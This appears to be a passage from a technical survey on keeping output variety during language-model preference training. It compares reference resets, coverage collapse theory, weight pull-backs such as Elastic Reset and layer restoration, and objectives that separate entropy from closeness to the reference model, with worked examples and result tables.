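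In the Instruct results, however, hard updates raised the raw win rate by 9.3 points but the length-controlled rate by only 2.5, and they made no difference on Arena-Hard. A raw rate below the controlled rate usually means that a model's answers are shorter than its rival's. This was the case with ordinary DPO, but with hard updates the raw rate was above the controlled rate, which suggests longer answers. Most of the 9.3-point gain therefore probably reflects the judge's bias toward longer answers.

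Resets may encourage this because each one restores DPO's push towards the length of the preferred answers to full strength. That push is strongest at the start of training, when the model and the reference are identical, and normally fades as the model learns to rank the pairs.

On Pythia 2.8B, models trained with TR-DPO generally wrote shorter answers than models trained with DPO at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. (In the one exception, the model had begun repeating words.) But a model trained with resets usually diverges further from the SFT model at the same beta, so it can still end up writing longer answers than a DPO model.

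### How often to reset

The best schedule varied a great deal between models. On Pythia 2.8B, $\alpha = 0.6$ won 42.4% of comparisons with DPO on the dialogues and lost 32.4%. The best setting for Llama 3, $\alpha = 0.8$, did very badly for Pythia on summaries of Reddit posts, winning 95 of 500 comparisons and losing 377. Hard updates every 64 steps also did badly there, winning 152 and losing 298. Training became unstable with $\alpha$ at 0.9 or $\tau$ below 16.

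The recommended hard schedule for Pythia updates the reference every 512 steps. The summaries provided only about 570 steps of training, so the reference moved once, shortly before the end. That version won 237 comparisons and lost 210, with a p-value of 0.049. Since Gorbatovski and colleagues tried twelve settings on this dataset, the result could easily be chance. The evidence on the dialogues is stronger, with a p-value of 0.008 for the same schedule and 0.0007 for $\alpha = 0.6$.

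The gains were also uneven across model sizes. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared TR-DPO with DPO on three sizes of Pythia, two datasets and both kinds of update, using the settings chosen on the smallest model. TR-DPO won more often than it lost in eight of the twelve comparisons. They also applied resets to two relatives of DPO. With IPO, which uses a squared loss, soft updates roughly doubled the controlled win rate on Llama 3 Base, from 14.4% to 29.5%. Soft updates at the same setting made almost no difference with KTO, which weights losses more heavily than gains.

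### Better answers, further from the SFT model

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether resets prevent overoptimisation by training Pythia 2.8B with several values of beta and plotting quality against KL divergence from the SFT model. They measured quality as GPT-4's average rating for coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness on 150 provocative prompts. The methods scored about the same near the SFT model, but as divergence increased, ordinary DPO declined first, while TR-DPO kept improving and reached a higher peak.

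Plotting quality against Self-BLEU, which measures overlap in wording between answers, showed a similar pattern. At the same Self-BLEU, models trained with resets scored higher on quality, so a developer who requires a minimum variety in wording could get better answers by using resets.

Resets don't necessarily preserve variety. Lowering beta made answers more alike with every method, and TR-DPO reached its best scores at a larger distance from the SFT model. A developer who picks the highest-scoring model may therefore get less variety than with ordinary DPO. Self-BLEU is also a poor measure of variety in meaning, which fell in the Olmo 3 stories while variety in wording rose.

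Moving further from the starting model did not lower average performance on MixEval, a collection of knowledge and reasoning tests. The Llama 3 Instruct model scored 75.7% after both DPO and TR-DPO with hard updates. Some scores on individual portions changed a lot, though. On the MATH portion, the model scored 61.0% before preference training, 65.2% after DPO and 51.6% after TR-DPO with hard updates. Some portions are too small to interpret. For example, every score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, was 0%, 25% or 50%.

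### How a fixed reference can stall training

The case for resets in reinforcement learning rests on a different problem. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, study whether a model keeps finding good answers while it trains. They measure coverage by the average number of samples needed to see a best-rated answer:

$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(Y^*_x \mid x)}\right]$$

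Here $Y^*_x$ is the set of answers with the highest reward for prompt $x$, and a lower $C_\pi$ means better coverage. If a model gives a best answer a quarter of the time on one prompt and an eighth of the time on another, $C_\pi$ is 6.

Good coverage at the start doesn't guarantee good coverage later, because reinforcement learning samples from the model being trained, and the best answer can become rarer. Suppose a model gives the best answer, with a reward of 1, 10% of the time. It gives a decent answer, with a reward of 0.9, 60% of the time, and thirty different wrong answers, with a reward of 0, 1% of the time each. The average reward is 0.64.

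In the simplified learner described earlier, the push on each answer is its probability multiplied by its advantage over the average reward. The push is 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036 for the best answer and 0.6 × 0.26 = 0.156 for the decent one. An answer gains probability only if its push exceeds the probability-weighted average push, which is about 0.095 here. The best answer therefore loses probability, even though the model's average reward is rising.

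Once the wrong answers have disappeared, the best answer starts to recover, but slowly, because the upward push on it is weaker when its probability is low. With only these two answers left, rising from 1 in 1,000 to 50% takes about 75 times as long as rising from 1 in 10 to 50%.

Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse and prove that it can become extreme. They construct a problem with a single prompt, on which the base model needs at most six samples on average to find the best answer, so taking the best of a few samples would solve it. They then train the model with REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO, using exact gradients to remove sampling noise. If training has to finish within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible reward, the number of samples the model needs to find the best answer grows during training to about $\exp(c/\sqrt{\varepsilon})$ for some constant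 $c$. Cutting $\varepsilon$ to a quarter roughly squares that number, and the training time grows with it.

A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent the collapse. For the model to finish within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, the penalty's coefficient, beta, has to be about as small as $\varepsilon$. A penalty that weak pulls the model back noticeably only after the best answer has become exponentially rare. The optimum still favours the best answer, but training can take impractically long to reach it.

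The proof shows that coverage collapse can happen, but not how common it is. Huang and colleagues expect it in practice because their construction is so simple. However, language models share weights between answers and train on many prompts at once, which could make the problem better or worse.

### The reset algorithm and its guarantee

Their solution, Approximate Policy Mirror Descent (APMD), divides training into rounds. At the start of round $t$, the current model $\pi_t$ becomes the reference. Training then aims for the optimum of the KL-penalised objective with that reference:

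$$\pi^*_t(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)\, e^{\eta\, r(x,y)}$$

Since $\eta = 1/\beta$, a small $\eta$ means a strong penalty, which keeps the target close to the current model. Training can then reach the target without losing good answers on the way. Each round improves the model only a little, but the next round starts from the improved model, so the improvements add up.

Training never reaches its target exactly, and errors could accumulate from one round to the next. The central theorem limits how large they may be. Over $T$ rounds, each new model must lie within this KL divergence of its target:

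$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi^*_t] \le \frac{1}{64\, C_{\text{base}}\, T^2 \log(eT)}$$

If every round meets this limit, the final model's average reward is within $\log(2C_{\text{base}})/(\eta T)$ of the maximum. For most prompts, every model produced during training gives a best-rated answer at least half as often as the base model does.

Suppose the base model needs six samples on average, rewards run from 0 to 1, beta is 1, and the developer wants to finish within 0.05 of the maximum. The formulas then require 50 rounds, with a KL error of at most about 0.0000002 in each. "Most prompts" means at least 77% of them. On the rest, the best answers may become much rarer.

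That limit on errors is very strict. Huang and colleagues prove that simplified versions of PPO, GRPO and other algorithms can meet it in a reasonable number of steps, but mainly under strong assumptions. They assume that training adjusts only a final layer of weights on top of frozen internal features, and that the reward is a linear function of those same features. The theory treats each answer as a single unit instead of a sequence of tokens, and covers tasks with one prompt and one answer. Real systems commonly take only one to four gradient steps per batch, so they are unlikely to come close to this accuracy in each round.

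In a numerical test on a modified version of the constructed problem, APMD reset the reference every 100 steps and improved steadily, while REINFORCE spent a long time on a plateau. The test illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence about language models.

### Why repeated resets can still remove variety

If every round reached its target exactly, the exponentials would multiply. After $t$ rounds the model would be:

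$$\pi_t(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\, e^{t\,\eta\, r(x,y)}$$

This is the single-round optimum with $t\eta$ in place of $\eta$. Ten rounds with beta at 1 lead to the same model as one round from the base model with beta at 0.1, so a penalty that looks strong in each round can be weak over the whole run.

The table shows the effect for $\eta = 1$. In the first two cases, the base model gives both answers equally often. The middle column uses a reward that perfectly matches raters who prefer one answer 60% to 40%. In the last column, both answers have the same reward, but the base model gives one of them 15 times as often as the other.

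| Exact rounds | Better answer, rewards 1 and 0 | Answer preferred by 60% of raters | Two equally good answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 15 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 60% | 15 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 69% | 15 to 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 88% | 15 to 1 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 98.3% | 15 to 1 |

The developer wants this concentration when the lower-reward answer is wrong, but if 40% of raters preferred that answer, resets gradually remove a legitimate alternative. After one round the model matches the raters, and after ten it gives the minority's answer less than 2% of the time. Stopping after a fixed number of rounds would limit this, but the objective doesn't determine when to stop. With a fixed reference, the penalty eventually balances the reward.

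The coverage guarantee doesn't protect the minority's answer, because it applies only to answers with the highest reward. When a program checks mathematics, thousands of correct solutions may share that reward. But a reward model rarely gives two stories exactly the same score, so the guarantee may apply to only one story. If three opening lines have rewards of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, it covers only the first.

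The guarantee covers the combined probability of equally good answers, not how that probability is divided among them. A model that used to solve a problem in five ways could stop using four of them and still satisfy the guarantee. Exact rounds would preserve the original proportions, as the last column shows, but real training can favour answers that are already common. Suppose that imperfect training multiplies the ratio between the probabilities of two equally good answers by 1.2 in each round. After ten rounds, a ratio of 15 to 1 has become 93 to 1. A penalty measured from a fixed reference would discourage that change. After a reset, the penalty is measured from the widened ratio, so it discourages a return to the original one.

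Resets can therefore keep good answers reachable even as the model's answers become less varied. A developer who cares about variety has to measure it each round against the base model or the original SFT model, because the KL divergence in the training log returns to zero after every reset.

### The reference is not the sampling model

PPO and GRPO already compare the model in training with a recent version of itself, which makes it easy to assume that they include a reference reset. The comparison has a different purpose. These algorithms usually generate a batch of answers and then make several updates with it. After the first update, the answers come from a slightly outdated model, so each token's contribution is multiplied by a ratio that corrects for the difference:

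$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{sample}}(\text{token})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{sample}}$ is the model that generated the batch. PPO clips this ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a token's ratio passes the limit in the direction training favours, moving it further doesn't improve the objective.

Clipping restrains the change within each batch, but it doesn't keep the model close to a fixed reference, because the next batch comes from the updated model and the ratio starts again at 1. A token whose probability rises by 20% with every batch becomes more than ten times as likely after 13 batches without exceeding the limit. A KL penalty towards a fixed reference would reflect the whole increase.

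Clipping is also a crude way to limit how far the policy moves within a batch. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rare token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Its ratio is 100, so PPO clips it, although only about 1% of the probability has moved. If a common token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.81 and PPO doesn't clip it, although 19% of the probability has moved. PPO therefore slows increases in the probability of rare tokens while allowing large changes to common ones. Qi and colleagues replace the ratio test with an estimate of how much probability has moved in total.

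The analysis of APMD separates the reference model from the source of the samples. In one version, the same model serves as both during a round. In another, every update uses fresh samples, so no correction ratio is needed, but the penalty still measures distance from the model at the start of the round. Huang and colleagues show that the second version needs the penalty just as much. Online versions of DPO also draw new answers from the current model but keep the original reference in the loss, so using fresh samples doesn't by itself reset the reference.

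### Reference schedules in published recipes

Developers use a wide range of schedules. Huang and colleagues describe several, including those of DeepSeekMath (an earlier mathematics model from DeepSeek), ProRL (a recipe for unusually long reinforcement learning) and Kimi K1.5 and K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero are open recipes for training reasoning models. The table compares these with InstructGPT, DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo 3.

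| Recipe | Reference | When it changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT | SFT model | Never |
| DeepSeekMath | A recent model | When DeepSeek retrains the reward model |
| DeepSeek-R1 | The latest model | Every 400 steps |
| ProRL | A recent model | Periodically, to stop the penalty from stalling training |
| Kimi K1.5 and K2 | The current model | At every round |
| DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero, Olmo 3 | None | – |

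ProRL resets the reference because, as the model moves away from a fixed one, the KL penalty can grow until it dominates the loss and updates become very small. Replacing the reference removes the accumulated penalty, so training can continue. The reset is a response to slow progress rather than a loss of variety, so a developer could reset many times without noticing that the answers had become more alike.

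DeepSeek's schedule resembles APMD's, but its penalty is much weaker. The theory calls for a beta of about 1 or more when rewards run from 0 to 1, so that each round stays close to its reference. DeepSeek-R1 used a coefficient of 0.001, which could let a model move far from its reference within 400 steps. The coverage guarantee therefore gives little reason to expect that good answers survived.

The Kimi recipes have no separate KL penalty, but their loss includes a reference. They compare the log-probability of each answer with its reward:

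$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

An answer whose reward is above the prompt's average, $\bar r(x)$, should become more probable than it was under $\pi_t$, the model at the start of the round, by an amount that depends on beta. Because $\pi_t$ changes every round, the loss resets the reference without a separate step.

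Using the average reward introduces a small bias. Suppose a quarter of the answers are correct, with a reward of 1, and beta is 1. The loss pushes correct answers toward 2.12 times their old probability and wrong ones toward 0.78 times. Those probabilities would add up to 111%, so the model cannot reach both targets. Huang and colleagues show that the bias favours staying close to the current model, and that a stronger penalty keeps the bias small. Kimi K1.5 also considered a baseline that estimates the exact correction from samples.

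Results from ProRL partly test whether resets protect coverage in a real language model. In Yang's tests, ProRL's model solved more problems than its starting model on the first attempt but slightly fewer within 128 attempts, and it never solved some problems that the starting model sometimes could. The theorem allows such losses on a minority of prompts, and ProRL doesn't meet its conditions, so these results don't refute it. But they show that periodic resets alone are not enough to keep every good answer within reach. Measuring the resets' contribution would require training the same model with and without them and comparing coverage at equal first-attempt accuracy.

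DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero have no KL penalty, so they have no reference to move. They rely on clipping to keep updates small, and both train successful reasoning models, so a reference is not essential for raising accuracy. In the theory, clipping limits how much a few answers with very large ratios can distort a batch, while the KL penalty keeps the model near its reference. Huang and colleagues do not establish whether clipping alone can preserve coverage.

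## Pulling the model back towards an earlier one

A pull-back moves the model's own weights towards an earlier version, whereas a reference reset moves only the anchor. Early work on pull-backs dealt with language drift, in which neural networks trained together on a task gradually stop using words as people do.

### Language drift

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, describe three forms of drift:

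- Structural drift drops parts of the grammar, so "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?".
- Semantic drift changes what words mean, as when "an old teaching" comes to mean "an old man".
- Functional drift separates words from actions, as when a network agrees to one trade and then makes another.

The networks first learn from human text, but later training rewards only success at the task. Any wording that the partner network interprets correctly earns the same reward, so nothing keeps the language close to human text.

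In the paper's main test, one network translated French captions into English and another translated that English into German. Training rewarded only the German. The initial BLEU scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, were 15.7 for the German and 29.4 for the English. Ordinary training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. The English began to contain repeated words and made-up words such as "cfighting".

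Models that reason before answering face a similar risk. *DeepSeek-R1* reported a mild case, in which the model mixed English and Chinese. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that drift can grow without limit when the reward depends only on the final answer, because the text before the answer can change without affecting the reward. The proof does not show that unlimited drift is likely. Drift under SFT is limited because the examples come from a fixed dataset.

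### Seeded iterated learning

Iterated learning is a theory of how human languages evolve. Each generation learns from a limited number of examples produced by the previous one, so regular patterns survive more easily than irregular ones. Lu and colleagues turn this into a training method:

1. Copy the current model, called the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher on the task for a fixed number of steps.
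3. Let the teacher write answers to the task's prompts.
4. Train the student to imitate those answers, discard the teacher and start again.

The student starts as the pretrained model in the first round, and each later round continues from the previous student, so the starting point slowly changes. The teacher drifts while it trains on the task, but the student learns only what it can from briefly imitating the teacher. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's, which suggests that imitation filtered out some of the odd wording.

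With this method, the German score rose by 12.6 points and the English score did not fall. Mixing pretraining data into ordinary training could also stop the drift, but the German score was 0.9 to 3.6 points lower than with seeded iterated learning. When Lu and colleagues stopped the method partway and continued with ordinary training, the English soon got worse. Pulling the model back had not removed the cause of the drift, so it had to continue throughout training. The evaluation measured the quality of the English but not how much several translations of the same sentence varied.

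### Elastic Reset

*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) replaces the imitation stage with operations on the weights, which take almost no time. Let $\theta_0$ be the initial model, $\theta$ the model in training and $\bar\theta$ a running average of $\theta$ that also starts at $\theta_0$.

1. After every training step, update the average: $\bar\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\theta + \eta\,\bar\theta$.
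2. Every $n$ steps, replace the model with the average: $\theta \leftarrow \bar\theta$.
3. Then set the average back to the initial model, $\bar\theta \leftarrow \theta_0$, and continue training.

Here $\eta$ is a decay rate just below 1, not the inverse of beta. The method can run with or without a KL penalty.

The paper's settings don't fit its description of the average as a compromise between the current and initial models. After $n$ steps, the initial weights make up a share $\eta^n$ of the average. At a decay rate of 0.995, that is 61% after 100 steps and 0.7% after 1,000. The translation experiment used a rate of 0.99 and reset the model every 23,000 steps, when almost none of the initial weights would remain. If the software followed the formula exactly, each reset returned the model to an average of its weights over roughly the last hundred steps. In that case, the improvement after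 a reset may come from smoothing out noisy updates. The software may instead have updated the average less often than the paper describes.

#### The translation game

Noukhovitch and colleagues used the same French–English–German game with newer networks, which they trained with REINFORCE. The table gives final BLEU scores, averaged over five runs.

| Method | German (task) | English (drift) |
| --- | --- | --- |
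| English translator frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| REINFORCE alone | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| With seeded iterated learning | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| With pretraining data mixed in | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| With a KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| With Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset scored 0.3 points lower on German than REINFORCE alone, but its English stayed as good as the frozen translator's. Seeded iterated learning did worse than REINFORCE alone on both measures, even after extensive tuning and advice from its inventors. Its earlier success may have depended on the older networks or on a different training method.

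#### Film reviews and technical questions

In the second test, GPT-2 completed film reviews and earned a reward for positive sentiment. Drift was the rise in the model's perplexity on real reviews, meaning how much worse it became at predicting them. Sentiment rose from 0.489 to 0.596 with PPO and to 0.611 with Elastic Reset, while perplexity rose from 32.45 to 33.45 and 33.32 respectively. The final differences between the methods are within the reported margins of error, but over the whole of training, Elastic Reset had less drift at each level of reward. Even without a KL penalty, it roughly matched the best PPO results with one.

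The third test trained LLaMA-7B to answer technical questions from Stack Exchange, using a reward model based on users' votes.

| Model | Gain in reward | Perplexity | HumanEval, one attempt | HumanEval, ten attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 0 | 4.43 | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| PPO | 0.81 | 4.62 | 7.8% | 10.7% |
| Elastic Reset | 0.96 | 4.57 | 11.0% | 13.0% |

PPO lowered the model's HumanEval programming score and Elastic Reset did not, but the gap on one attempt is only about five of the 164 problems. The reward gains are averages over three reward models, which may share the same flaws because they were trained on the same kind of votes. None of the three tests measured variety. The score for ten attempts comes closest, but it measures how many problems the model solves at least once.

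### Averaging the weights of two models

The simplest way to pull a model back is weight interpolation, which averages the current weights with the earlier ones, giving the earlier ones a share $\lambda$. If training has moved a weight from 0.40 to 0.80, a $\lambda$ of 0.25 brings it back to 0.70. The effect on the model's answers is harder to predict, because a network's output isn't a simple sum of its weights.

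An idealised case shows what to expect. Suppose the log-odds between two answers depend linearly on the weights, and the earlier model is also the reference. If training has reached the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, interpolation gives a model $\pi_\lambda$ with:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\lambda(A)}{\pi_\lambda(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}$$

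This is the optimum for a larger penalty weight, $\beta/(1-\lambda)$. The table gives the results when the reference gives A and B equally often, 60% of raters prefer A, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| Share of earlier weights ($\lambda$) | Probability of A | Equivalent beta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 98.3% | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 73% | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 60% | 1 |

Moving the weights halfway back to the earlier model recovers much less than half of the lost variety. In this idealised case, interpolation also offers no better trade-off between reward and variety than training with a higher beta. It is more practical, though, because a developer can try many values of $\lambda$ on a finished model, whereas each value of beta requires its own training run. Any further benefit must come from differences between real training and the idealised case.

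Wortsman and colleagues introduced this kind of averaging in 2022 as WiSE-FT. They mixed a fine-tuned model with its pretrained version, which improved accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of input without reducing it on the fine-tuning task. WARP (Ramé and colleagues, 2024) brought averaged weights into RLHF but used them differently. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) describes WARP's moving average as an anchor that changes during training and helps keep the model from forgetting pretrained knowledge. On that description, the average acts like a gradually updated reference and does not replace the model's weights.

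### Returning to an early SFT checkpoint

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) apply WiSE-FT within the SFT stage in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on worked mathematics solutions for ten passes through the data. First-attempt accuracy kept rising, but the chance of solving a problem within 32 attempts peaked early and then fell. Averaging the late model's weights equally with those from the end of the first pass raised both measures. The merged model beat the late model on one attempt and the early model on many attempts.

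They explain this by how success is spread across problems. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves one and never solves the other. Both average 50% on the first attempt. With four attempts per problem, the first model has a 94% chance of solving each problem at least once, while the second still solves only one of the two. Long SFT pushed success rates towards 0% and 100%, and merging partly reversed this. Raising the sampling temperature also evened out the success rates, but it lowered average accuracy.

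With reinforcement learning, the merged model also reached higher first-attempt accuracy with less data than either the early or the late SFT model. Dang and colleagues measured variety directly during ordinary SFT and found that answers, sequences of calculations and meanings all became more alike. They judged the merged models mainly by accuracy and coverage, so it is an inference that merging improves variety.

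### Restoring some of the base model's layers

The strongest evidence on variety comes from *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and Soh, 2026). Its method, Selective Layer Restoration, restores the pretrained weights of only one continuous block of a tuned model's layers, without further training.

To choose the block, they ask the model for a random digit or letter from a stated range, such as 0 to 5. Quality is the total probability of valid replies, and variety is the entropy over those replies:

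$$D = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

An even choice among six digits has an entropy of 1.79 nats. A model that gives one digit 90% of the time and the others 2% each has an entropy of 0.49. Of the blocks that retain at least 90% of the tuned model's quality score, the method picks the one with the highest entropy. The search takes up to an hour on one GPU. It selected six layers in Llama 3.1 8B, 16 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 11 in Gemma 2 9B.

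Zhang and colleagues then tested the restored models on poems, stories and jokes. They measured variety by the distance between embeddings and quality by a language-model judge's scores. On average, variety rose by 42.5% and quality fell by 2.1%. Averaging all the weights with the base model's raised variety less, by 27.3%, and lowered quality more, by 6.0%.

A test with checkable answers avoids the weaknesses of embeddings. It used 40 questions, such as "Name a national park in the United States", with 128 sampled answers to each. Restoring layers raised the number of different correct answers by 169.5% on average, while the share of correct answers fell by only 1.8%. The choice of layers mattered. Restoring the same number at the start of the network changed little, and restoring the last ones made Qwen much less accurate.

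The mathematics results are less convincing. The restored models did better at every number of attempts, but the test used only problems that the tuned model had failed when always choosing its most likely token. That selection puts the tuned model at a disadvantage against any model that makes different mistakes. The percentages for writing and questions are relative to the tuned model, so they don't show how much of the base model's variety returned. All three models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

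### Anchored Learning

Wang and colleagues use Anchored Learning to limit forgetting during SFT. In each round, the current model learns to match an anchor that blends its own predictions with those of a frozen SFT model. The frozen model has already learned the new task, while the current model starts as it was before that training. The standard blend averages the two models' logits, the scores from which a model calculates its token probabilities.

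Returning to the starting model undoes the SFT, but each round then moves the model back towards the SFT version. Anchored Learning is therefore a slower way to train a model on a new task, not a pull-back in the usual sense. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. "Other abilities" is the average score on six tests of knowledge, programming and arithmetic, calculated from the paper's individual scores.

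| Training | iGSM (mathematics) | Other abilities | MedCalc (medical calculation) | Other abilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.4% | 57.1% | 13.3% | 57.1% |
| Ordinary SFT | 100% | 1.7% | 57.4% | 2.6% |
| SFT with a fixed KL penalty | 60.6% | 11.9% | 35.6% | 9.2% |
| SFT at a tenth of the learning rate | 93.0% | 49.6% | 54.4% | 47.8% |
| Anchored Learning | 93.6% | 53.3% | 56.3% | 51.1% |

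The paper's summary puts the remaining loss at under 5%, but on MedCalc these scores fell by 6 points. A lower learning rate also prevented most of the damage, so the fairest measure of Anchored Learning's benefit is its lead of about 3 to 4 points over that simpler option. After the model learned three tasks in a row, that lead disappeared, and its other abilities averaged 51.8% with Anchored Learning and 52.3% with the low learning rate. But Anchored Learning preserved the earlier tasks much better. Final accuracy on iGSM, the first task, was 70.0%, compared with 33.0% with the low learning rate.

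If each of the five rounds had matched its blend exactly, the logits would have moved 97% of the way to the SFT model's, so stopping after five rounds doesn't by itself explain why the model forgot so much less. The tests measured only accuracy, not variety. Training took about 1.5 to 2 times as much time and memory as ordinary SFT.

### Which model, how often and how far

The experiments with true pull-backs made very different choices.

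| Method | Earlier model | Timing | Strength | Variety measured after the pull-back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeded iterated learning | Student from the previous round | Every round | Depends on the length of imitation | No |
| Elastic Reset | Running average of the weights | Twice per run | Full replacement | No |
| Dang and colleagues | SFT model after an early pass | Once, after SFT | 50% | Mainly coverage |
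| Zhang and colleagues, averaging | Base model | Once, after tuning | 50% to 90% | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, layers | Base model | Once, after tuning | 6 to 16 whole layers | Yes |

The choice of earlier model limits how much variety pulling back can restore. In the Olmo 3 Think model, SFT had already removed 62% of the base model's variety, and the later stages caused no further net loss, so returning to the SFT model would probably restore almost nothing. In the Instruct model, DPO and reinforcement learning removed another 28 points, so the SFT model would be a more useful target. Recovering what SFT removed requires pulling the model back towards the base model or a very early SFT checkpoint.

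Frequency and strength need to be chosen together. Suppose each round of training moves the weights a distance $d$ in the same direction, and each pull-back then returns a share $\lambda$ of the way to a fixed earlier model. The distance remaining after each pull-back settles at:

$$D = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\,d$$

The model ends up one round's movement away from the earlier model when $\lambda$ is 0.5, and nine rounds' movement away when $\lambda$ is 0.1. If the earlier model also moves forward, as in seeded iterated learning, the total distance has no such limit.

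Pulling a model back very often to a very recent version is a special case, because it can amount to lowering the learning rate. Elhady and colleagues taught Llama 2 new languages by further pretraining. At fixed intervals, they averaged the current weights with those from the start of the interval, giving the earlier weights a 92% share. With an interval of one step, this formula is the same as cutting the learning rate to 8% of its value, so it should give results close to those from training at a tenth of the learning rate. On a test of learning patterns from examples in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.7% before training on Basque, 20.1% after ordinary training and 42.7% with averaging after every step. Training at a tenth of the learning rate scored only 29.4%, so the software may have differed from the formula. The best interval was one step for Basque and Indonesian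 and ten for Arabic. These tests measured accuracy and perplexity, not response variety.

None of these methods uses a measured loss of variety to decide when to pull the model back. Noukhovitch and colleagues chose their reset times by judging when the model seemed to be overfitting, and they list this as a weakness. A developer could instead sample 16 answers to a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals. A fall in variety of meaning over two successive checks, with no rise in the length-controlled win rate, would be a reasonable trigger. The developer could then test several values of $\lambda$ and keep the smallest one that restores enough variety. This procedure is untested, and the developer would need to make the final choice of $\lambda$ using a different measure of variety from the one that triggered the pull-back.

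### Where pulling back fails

Pulling the weights back can undo useful learning along with the drift. After the first Elastic Reset in the translation game, the German score dropped slightly and took up to 5,000 steps to recover. If training ends just after a pull-back, the model has no chance to regain what it lost. Zhang and colleagues found that restoring layers reduced quality most for long writing, by 2.6% for poems and 3.0% for stories. They suggest that the restored layers had held some of what the model learned about people's preferences.

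Averaging can also fail completely when two models store the same ability in different ways. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn will multiply it by 6 whether the weights are 2 and 3 or −2 and −3. Averaging these pairs gives weights of 0 and 0, so the merged network outputs zero for every input. Two versions of one model usually stay close enough to avoid this, but long training or a high learning rate makes it more likely. Testing a few values of $\lambda$ reveals the problem, because the merged model will be much worse than both originals.

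Pulling a model back towards the base model may restore behaviour that tuning was meant to remove, such as ignoring the question, rambling or complying with dangerous requests. This could happen even if average quality falls only slightly. The experiments covered translation, reviews, technical questions, creative writing, general knowledge and mathematics, none of which tests whether a model still refuses to explain how to make a bomb. A developer would need to repeat the safety tests after every pull-back, because each merged model is new and untested.

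## Changing the objective or the data to keep variety

A pull-back restores an earlier model's behaviour indiscriminately, including behaviour that developers wanted to remove. Changing the training objective or data lets them be more selective. Most of these methods need another training run, and one needs new pretraining. Raising the sampling temperature or rewording the prompt takes far less compute, but neither has fully restored the base model's variety in experiments so far.

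### Separate weights for variety and closeness

The KL penalty in the shared objective does two jobs, because KL divergence is the difference between two quantities:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}] = H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is high when the model gives answers that are improbable under the reference, and the entropy $H(\pi)$ is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. Beta multiplies both terms, so lowering it to let the model improve also weakens the incentive for variety.

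Slocum and colleagues give each term its own weight, in a method they call Soft Preference Learning:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \alpha\,H(\pi) - \beta\,H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\alpha}\right)$$

The entropy weight $\alpha$ now determines how much a difference in reward changes the odds between two answers. The ratio $\beta/\alpha$ determines how much of the reference model's own preferences the new model keeps. Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives the ordinary objective. The method also has a DPO version, which needs no separate reward model:

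$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

The table applies the formula for the optimum to two earlier examples. In one, the reference gives two answers equally often and 60% of raters prefer the first. In the other, the answers have equal rewards, but the reference gives one of them 15 times as often.

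| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Answer preferred by 60% of raters | Two equally good answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 98.3% | 15 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 88% | 15 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 88% | 3.9 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 60% | 1.3 to 1 |

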